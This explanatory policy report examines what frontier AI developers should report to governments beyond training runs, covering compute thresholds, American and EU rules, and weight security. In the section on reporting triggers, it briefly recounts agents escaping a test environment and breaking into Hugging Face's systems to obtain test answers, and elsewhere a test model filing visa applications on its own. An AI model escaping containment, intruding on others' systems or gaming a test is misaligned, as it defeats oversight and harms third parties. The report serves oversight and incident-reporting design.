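# What AI Developers Should Report to Government Beyond Training Runs

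## How reporting began with training runs and what the rules cover now

Reporting rules for advanced AI require or ask the companies that build the most capable models to tell a government about their work and its dangers. The first broad rules of this kind appeared in the United States in 2023 and 2024, and they applied when a company trained, or planned to train, a very large model. Later laws and bills mostly use model size to determine which companies must report, but the reports now also cover model theft, dangerous abilities found in testing, AI agents that act outside their limits, and the use of unreleased models inside the company.

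### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on frontier models. To make one, a developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. The resulting numbers are the model weights. They hold nearly everything the developer paid for, and they are easy to carry. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can usually retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

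An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in widely used software. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the model's safeguards or make it do harm. Nobody knows in much detail what a new model can do until someone runs these tests.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, as the data passes through it, and about four more in the pass that corrects the weights. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which is the threshold in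 most American rules.

### Why compute came first

Regulators chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and usually before it starts. The calculation is simple, as the Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 shows (Federal Register, 2024). The rule covered training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical speed, so about a month is more realistic. An official with a list of the chips could check the developer's figures in a few minutes.

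The executive order behind the rule defined the models of concern partly by their performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer cannot measure how well a model performs such tasks before training it, so the department used the operation count to decide who had to report.

Counting training operations also kept the group of reporting companies small. Commerce estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them rich, and that the new paperwork would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. It noted that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the threshold was meant for the next generation.

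Compute measures what goes into a model rather than what comes out. The order implicitly reflected this limitation by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, where a small model might already be dangerous. The compute figure also doesn't change if a thief copies the weights or a tester finds a new hazard a month after release.

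### What the first rule already covered

The early reporting regime covered more than training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about the industrial base behind national defense. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and then proposed a permanent rule.

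That rule had two steps. Each quarter, a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it was carrying out a large training run or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which had to cover at least four topics:

- training activities, and how the company protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and the physical and cyber protections around them
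- the results of red-teaming, with any measures the company had taken in response
- other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security

So custody of weights and test results were on the federal list from the start. The training run only opened the conversation.

The rule would have given the government a fair picture of the industry but would have been poor at alerting it to incidents, a weakness that anyone drafting a successor should notice. According to the preamble, companies that had already reported would have to pass on "additions, updates, or changes" to what they had told the bureau. But the operative text tied the quarterly notice to training runs and clusters alone, and the bureau's questions followed only from such a notice. A company that had finished its last large model and planned no other could truthfully affirm that it had no "applicable activities"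 in a quarter when someone stole its weights. The biggest developers train almost without pause, so in practice the questions would have reached them every quarter. Even then, the government might not have learned of a late April theft until August, because the next notice was due in mid-July and the company had 30 days to answer the questions that followed.

Commerce never made the rule final, so it did not take effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which put no reporting duty on developers. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) cites the newer order among the foundations of current policy. The first federal mandate lasted less than fifteen months, and the president could end it alone because Congress had never written it into law.

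### Reporting to government, publishing, and sharing

Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential, which distinguishes a report to government from public disclosure. Customers, researchers and journalists can check a published document against what they see, but a confidential report can include details that would help a thief or a rival, such as how an intruder got in. Some drafts would require both from the same company. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to report incidents in confidence to an official in the Commerce Department. They could black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, as long as the official received the full version.

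A second set of distinctions comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines its three subjects as follows.

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. It is normally voluntary and runs in several directions, and its purpose is to learn and prevent.
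- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, from company to authority, and usually rests on a legal duty.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The company's own technical, legal and security staff mostly lead it, in real time.

Suppose an intruder copies part of a model's weights. The security team responds by cutting off the stolen credentials. The company reports the incident to the agency, then shares a warning about the intruder's technique with other developers. A rule that confuses response, reporting and sharing can do harm. If a frank conversation between two companies can trigger a legal duty, their lawyers will advise them to talk less openly. The agency also needs staff who can act on a notice at any hour, and a reporting mandate alone doesn't provide them.

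The brief favors narrow mandatory triggers and would leave near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, to voluntary reporting. This is unsurprising, since the Forum's members would have to do the reporting. The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead make some near misses reportable. The definitions are useful whichever side is right about near misses.

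They leave out the many compulsory reports that are not prompted by an incident, though. The 2024 rule called for quarterly notices even when nothing had gone wrong, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to summarize the risks from internal use of their models every three months. It helps to distinguish event reports, due after something happens or comes to light; periodic reports, due at fixed intervals regardless; and change notices, due when something in an earlier report has changed. Periodic reports suit evaluation results fairly well, but clearly not news of a theft.

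### The instruments in December 2026

The table lists the main instruments with a settled recipient or a clear legal standing.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Who receives the information | Does it bind? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | Companies with training runs above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | The order's 2024 survey was mandatory; the rule never bound anyone | Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025; the rule never became final |
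| California SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | California Office of Emergency Services | Yes | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same group as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Yes, once in force | Law since December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
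| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The AI Office | No, but it is a recognized way to show compliance with the Act | In use since August 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers and models that Commerce would designate | Secretary of Commerce | Not unless it passes | In House committee |
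| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties at two larger sizes | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general could opt in | Not unless it passes | House bill, not law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of highly cyber-capable models that volunteer | National security agencies | No | In effect since June 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | None for the dated commitments | No | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |
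| Task force demand for incident notices | All AI companies, according to the task force | The federal task force | The task force calls it mandatory but has named no penalty | The reporting system is still to come |

The binding duties in force today come from California and the European Union. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's law that December, and amendments then brought it close to California's. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. The EU still uses almost the same trigger as the old rules. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the compute threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Providers must also report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the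 Code of Practice or by other means. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025 but remains subject to the Act.

#### The bills in Congress

The two House reporting bills differ in how they decide which developers to cover. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has no compute threshold. Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the developers that fall within them. This avoids relying on a blunt operation count, but no developer would have to report until Commerce finishes. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act sets its threshold in the text. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, would report "critical safety incidents," the bill's term for events such as theft of weights or loss of control of a model.

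Heavier duties under Obernolte's bill depend on money, counted over the preceding three years:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It would also report periodically on risks from internal use.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. It would also hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work.

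The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This works well if dangerous models need more and more compute, but poorly if they come to need less.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor for Moran's bill and shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The AI Kill Switch Act is also only a proposal. Anthropic has drafted a bill too, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company intends to rewrite the passage that would override some state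 laws.

#### Voluntary access and the White House task force

The Trump administration has mostly preferred agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2, 2026. It offers national security agencies early access to the most cyber-capable models but gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Early access differs from a report because officials get the model itself and can run their own tests, though they may learn nothing about a break-in at the company or what its staff use the model for. Outsiders also could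 not easily judge the arrangement. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asks the president to publish the framework behind the order.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It had no deadlines until December 3, when the six signatories accepted some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim for a review by an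 independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments involves reporting to the government. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the signatories.

Incident reporting rules came separately and quickly. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The next day the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and remedy them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force described compliance as a national security obligation, not a voluntary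 step, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

That may not count as a mandate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and a company that hopes to sell to the government has good reason to answer a request from someone in his position. But the government would need a law or rule to fine a company that refused, and the task force's first formal meeting, on October 15, did not discuss any new ones, Stan reported. The meeting adopted a charter and started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a system through which companies would give early warning of breaches,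 hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems.

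## Deciding which developments belong on the list

When a company reports a training run, the government learns that a large model is coming and roughly how large it will be, but not what the finished model can do, who else has a copy, or what the company does to the model afterward.

### How danger can rise or spread without a new run

Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, the work that follows the main training run. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller, specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to favor whatever scored well. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern, so compute may keep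 rising. But a regulator who used training compute to judge ability would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then applies 5×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. California counts both, because its statute, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. The total is 9.5×10^25 operations, five percent below the threshold of 10^26, so California would not treat this as a frontier model even if it were better than any other model at breaking into power grids.

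The gain from that second step could be large. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements after the main run can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A 5-fold gain would make the model perform like one that had 4.5×10^26 operations of ordinary training, more than four times the threshold. The paper puts the hardware cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so the reinforcement learning might cost $3.5 million. The EU's lower threshold would catch this model, but a developer can keep a training run just below any threshold.

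*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) tries to measure several such shortcuts. The gain from fine-tuning appeared modest, at about 2 percent once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. Reusing an existing model had a larger effect. Training a new model on an older one's outputs, called distillation, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves between 20 and 76 percent. The paper acknowledges that these figures are rough, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

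A developer can also get better results from a model without changing its weights by using more computing each time someone runs it, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem hundreds of times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing at the time of use can replace about 100 times the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. Neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counts those extra operations. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use. The expense limits the danger somewhat, because anyone who misuses such a model has to pay for the extra computing on every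 task. A hostile government can afford this more easily than a lone criminal.

Better software around the model costs much less. Ansari describes how a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once it can use tools, keep a memory and work in a loop.

The danger can also spread without any change to the model, when someone copies the weights. The developer then has no training notice to file, and officials can do little afterward because, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts it, weights cannot be "unreleased."

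### What compute is still good for

Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute as a trigger. They point out that compute is simple to calculate early and picks out few companies, which attracted regulators, and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower its model's score on one benchmark without losing much of value, but with a given training method it can't cut compute without weakening the model.

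They treat compute as only a rough indicator of danger. More compute usually means better predictions of the data, better predictions usually mean more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They would therefore use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and base the required safeguards on what the examination finds. The researcher Sara Hooker is more critical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion paper to *Beyond Training*, quotes her description of fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Her objection is strong against a rule that relies on the threshold alone, but much weaker against one that uses the threshold to draw up a list of companies, since a company that keeps one strong model under 10^26 is probably training others well above it.

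Compute is an objective measure only once someone has decided what to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this figure left out the stronger model from which V3 learned. They want developers to count everything a project spends, including abandoned attempts, and to submit an itemized account that an auditor can check. The Frontier Model Forum has recommended leaving abandoned attempts out. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning then took about 1 percent as much compute. Their advice is outdated because developers have since shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. California's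 broader count now looks like the better choice.

The filter will also catch more models each year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A second, financial threshold keeps the list of companies short. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

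The main alternative is to define the covered models by what they can do. Senator Mark Warner's draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) would cover any model that shows, or "could be modified to" show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. That wording covers the 9.5×10^25 model and allows for fine-tuning. But a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies, and one that avoids testing can truthfully say it doesn't know. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by having the Commerce Department designate the models. It would also cover a company that modifies someone else's model enough to push it over the department's threshold.

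A drafter can combine the two approaches by using compute and money to decide which companies must report from the first day, and letting the agency add others whose models prove dangerous. Once a company is covered, its duty to report should depend on what happens to its models or what it learns about them. California's law only partly does this, because it defines a critical safety incident by reference to frontier models. A company with five models above 10^26 would have no duty to report the theft of its 9.5×10^25 model, even if someone died as a result. Extending the incident duties to all of a covered company's general-purpose models, perhaps except plainly weak ones, would close the gap.

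### What a government would do with the information

The United States has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong, and Moran presents his bill as a remedy, according to the Office of Rep. Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. But a government also needs a use for what it learns. In national security, the main uses are early warning, defense, counterintelligence and planning.

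Warning time runs from the day a developer learns of a danger to the day an adversary can exploit it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An agency told about such a model on the first day of internal availability would have at least six weeks more warning than one that learned of it from the announcement.

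Officials can use that time for defense by getting software makers to fix flaws, telling power grid operators what to look for, or helping companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders better.

Wasil and colleagues describe a counterintelligence scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. The company might notice a strange transfer of data, and the intelligence agencies might already know that the foreign state wanted the model. Each would need the other's information to understand what had happened.

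Planning is slower. Officials have to decide how many specialists to hire, which emergencies to rehearse, and whether to ask for new laws. A single report rarely matters much to these decisions, but a series can show how fast the danger is growing.

These uses sometimes conflict. Defenders want a warning to reach many people quickly, while counterintelligence officers may prefer to keep quiet to avoid alerting the thief. It also matters who receives a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the federal government to take the lead on serious national security risks, because states often lack the resources and expertise. They find it confusing that some state laws still restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use.

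### A test for each candidate

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has the widest catalogue of what developers could report. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list comes partly from people inside the industry. The paper calls what it lists "decision-relevant information" and sorts it into three categories.

| Category | What it contains | Who would receive it |
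|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of leading models; current and upcoming training runs; current and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety evaluations; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards and methods for making models behave as intended; security standards, staff screening and other risk management, including cases where it failed | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |

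Training runs are one of eight kinds of content in the catalogue. A drafter can use the catalogue to check that nothing important is missing, but requiring developers to report everything in it would be a serious mistake. The cybersecurity appendix alone includes a list of the software components behind each training run, their known weaknesses, and the locations of the data centers, all of which would be useful to a foreign spy.

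Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. In their example, from July 2026, OpenAI agents running partly on an unreleased model escaped from a test environment. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. State laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this, because most of their reporting triggers depend on death, injury or enormous damage.

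The principle identifies the right goal, but it would be hard to enforce as a legal duty. A company lawyer can't easily judge in the middle of the night what would change an official's mind, and a company that has seen many strange incidents may sincerely think that one more is unremarkable. It works better as guidance for the people who write the list. Wasil and colleagues add the practical side by asking whether officials would detect a threat, pass the news to the right person and respond in time. From these sources a drafter can build five questions to ask about any candidate:

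1. Would the government otherwise not know, or not know in time?
2. Could an agency act on the information?
3. Can the developer observe the event?
4. Does it change between training runs?
5. Is the report worth more than its cost and the risk of a leak?

Many existing triggers are poor at capturing developments the government would not otherwise know about. The government would learn from the news that an incident had killed more than 50 people, but it might never hear that an engineer had noticed an alarming ability during ordinary work. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the 2023 executive order required the company to report such a finding only if it came from a formal safety test.

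An agency can act on a report without stopping the model, by issuing a warning, opening an investigation or running its own tests under existing powers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). A final order would last 90 days unless renewed. Even when an agency has such powers, a report achieves nothing if it reaches a junior official who doesn't know whom to call, a failure that Wasil and colleagues considered plausible in 2024.

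A reporting trigger should depend on something the developer can observe, such as an access log entry, an alarm or a test result. Whether a model meant to deceive anyone is much harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make a company settle such questions before it reports, because the reports are supposed to supply the evidence. A duty to report what is observed gives companies a reason not to look, so it should come with minimum requirements for testing and monitoring.

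Whether something belongs in the notice of a training run depends mostly on whether it can change between runs. The amount of training data and the number of weights are fixed once a run ends, so they can stay in the notice. Custody of the weights, the tools around the model and the company's internal uses of it can change at any time, so they need their own reporting triggers.

The comparison of value and cost can be written as an inequality. A report is worth requiring if

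p × B > C + q × L

where p is the chance that the report changes the outcome, B is the harm this would avoid, C is the cost of writing and reading the report, q is the chance of a damaging leak, and L is the harm from that leak. Suppose a report costs $50,000 and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage. The right-hand side is then $150,000. If the report might prevent an attack costing $1 billion, it pays for itself when it has better than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of doing so.

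These numbers are invented, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify reporting almost anything. The questions about knowledge and action guard against this, because p is zero when officials already know or can do nothing. Extra detail can raise both B and L. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be very useful both to a defender and to a terrorist who intercepted it. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggests forms that allow a lot of information but require very little, which would reduce both the cost and the exposure. It also proposes a voluntary national reporting hub, which it estimates would cost the government $10 million to $25 million a year.

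A rival test ties reporting to the developer's own safety argument. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would have each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be a reportable incident. The advantages are that the developer knows in advance what counts and that near misses qualify without a separate definition. But a developer that makes few claims in its case will have little to report. The proposal also concentrates on publicly released models, so unless it were extended to internal use, it could miss an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

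### Three candidates

The first candidate, an intruder copying a model's weights, clearly belongs on the list. Without a reporting duty, the government would probably not know about the theft, because the thief won't announce it and the company may prefer to keep quiet. Once told, investigators could look for the intruder and warn other developers. The company can often see the theft in its access logs, but a skilled thief may leave little trace, so the duty to report should start when the company discovers the theft. The theft can happen whether or not the company is training a model. The initial notice doesn't need to contain technical secrets, so a leak of it would do little damage.

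It is harder to decide whether developers should report a new ability in an old model. Suppose an engineer gives a year-old model better tools and finds that it can now break into a common type of industrial controller. A report would be the government's only way to learn this before an attacker made the same discovery, and the government could then press the manufacturer for a fix. But another company might never have tried the experiment, so the duty will produce patchy information unless developers also have to retest their models. A leak is the larger worry, because a complete description of the attack would give an attacker most of what they need to carry it out. The item belongs on the list if the first notice states the target and severity and the developer sends the method through a more secure channel.

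Routine benchmark gains do not belong on the list. Suppose a model's score on a standard programming test rises from 71 to 74 percent. The developer can measure this, and it may well happen between training runs. But companies usually advertise such scores when they release a model, and no agency would do anything differently in response to a three-point gain. A developer that ran twenty benchmarks on a new version every week and reported each result would send over a thousand notices a year, and officials would soon stop reading them. The long-run trend in scores, especially those of unreleased models, is still useful for planning, but a periodic summary can provide it.

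The wording has to separate gains that give a model a dangerous new ability from other gains. Moran's bill makes "capabilities that could materially enable" serious cyberattacks reportable without requiring that they be new. A cautious developer could conclude that each small improvement to an already dangerous model requires another notice. Limiting the duty to abilities that are new, or materially greater than those the company has already reported, would remove this doubt.

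## Reporting changes in the security and custody of model weights

A duty to report stolen weights is fairly easy to justify. The case for also reporting weaker protection, extra copies or a new owner is less obvious, because nothing has gone wrong yet when these changes happen. It depends on how much a thief would gain from the weights and how late the developer is likely to notice a theft.

### What a thief gains

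*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could therefore produce 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, for $1,000 without paying for the training.

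Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it can't control a copy on somebody else's computers or get that copy back. RAND counts one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

The danger is limited because a thief needs powerful chips to run a large model, and newer models will overtake the stolen one. But a hostile state has the chips, and a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that the latest models may now rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups, so a theft could accelerate cyberattacks or contribute to a new pandemic.

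The Commerce Department gave another reason when it proposed its 2024 rule in the Federal Register. Defense suppliers were building AI models into their products, and the department wanted to know which models were secure enough to rely on, because hostile actors might disable or manipulate them. A rule should therefore cover tampering with weights as well as copying them. For example, an attacker who secretly altered the weights might make a model write faulty code for one customer.

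### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
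| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

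Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND matched them to 38 methods of attack, which range from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Strength against one method doesn't make up for weakness against another. If a company guards its main copy well but leaves a spare on an ordinary server, a thief can still steal the weights from that server.

In 2026 the levels serve mainly as shorthand. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the leading companies' security broadly equivalent to SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, put most of them a little lower, just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. Both are estimates, because the companies don't publish their levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible," and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to write a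 standard for it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found promises about weight security in 11 of 12 published company policies. Neither House bill refers to RAND's security levels. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to them by having each company state which attackers its security should stop. At a minimum, these are insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state, which roughly corresponds to SL3.

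A drafter could ask developers to state their security level but would be unwise to rely on the answer alone. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that reports "SL3" should therefore also say who tested the claim and when.

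### Descriptions, change notices and event reports

Officials need to know how a developer normally protects its model weights, when that protection gets worse, and when someone steals or tries to steal the weights. Each needs a separate reporting duty because the information becomes available at different times.

A standing description of normal conditions would say, for each model, who owns the weights, who holds copies and in which countries, which attackers the security is meant to stop, and how many people can read the weights directly. The number of people is worth reporting because some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, though others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The description should also cover copies outside the company, such as those held by a cloud provider or by a customer that runs the model on its own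 premises.

A developer sends a change notice when something in the description has become materially worse or custody has changed. There is a precedent in a comment on the 2024 Commerce proposal, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommends that the first report describe all existing security measures and that each later quarterly report list the changes. Quarterly updates would suit gradual changes, but a sudden drop in protection needs a quicker notice because a thief might need only a day or two to exploit it.

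An event report covers theft, tampering and serious attempts, but it will often come late. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Officials would receive no event report during those years, but honest descriptions of companies' security would at least show them which companies a skilled intruder could probably enter.

#### How long it takes to copy a model

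A change to the limit on outgoing data can matter as much as a security incident, because the limit affects how quickly an intruder could steal a model. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder who can send out 10 megabytes a second could copy the whole model in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, which fits within a weekend, when fewer people are watching.

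Suppose that hardware prevents more than one gigabyte a day from leaving. Stealing 1,000 gigabytes of model weights would then take 1,000 days, which gives the security team almost three years to notice. If an engineer raises the limit to 100 gigabytes a day to speed up a research project, the time falls to ten days. The developer may still satisfy SL4, because the hardware limit still exists. But a nearly hopeless theft has become practical, so the developer should report the change even though nobody has broken in.

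RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic gives some support to each side. A chat service that sends 2,000 bytes of text a day to each of 100 million users sends 200 gigabytes in total, far above a one-gigabyte limit. Spread over 1,000 servers, though, this is only 0.2 gigabytes each, so a limit on each server would not interfere with the service. A thief who controlled one server would still need 1,000 days to copy the model, but one who controlled all 1,000 could copy a different part from each and finish in a day.

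The shortest copying time is therefore

T = S ÷ (n × r)

where S is the size of the model in bytes, n is the number of machines an intruder could plausibly control at once, and r is the daily limit for each machine. A reporting trigger based on T works better than one based on r. It would cover a company that raised the limit, but also one that put ten times as many machines within an intruder's reach or compressed the model to half its size. A drafter might require a notice whenever T falls by half, or falls below some minimum such as 100 days. The estimate of n takes judgment, so the developer should have to explain it.

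Other changes need simpler triggers. A developer could report when a copy of the weights goes to a new organization or country, when the number of people who can read the weights rises by a quarter, or when the developer switches off a major protection for more than a day. It would not report software updates, staff turnover or repairs that leave protection as good as before.

### What the laws and bills require

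The 2024 Commerce proposal included questions about the ownership, possession and protection of model weights, which came close to requesting a standing description of these arrangements. It sensibly separated ownership from possession, since one company may own a model stored in another's data center. It would not have required companies to report a theft when it happened.

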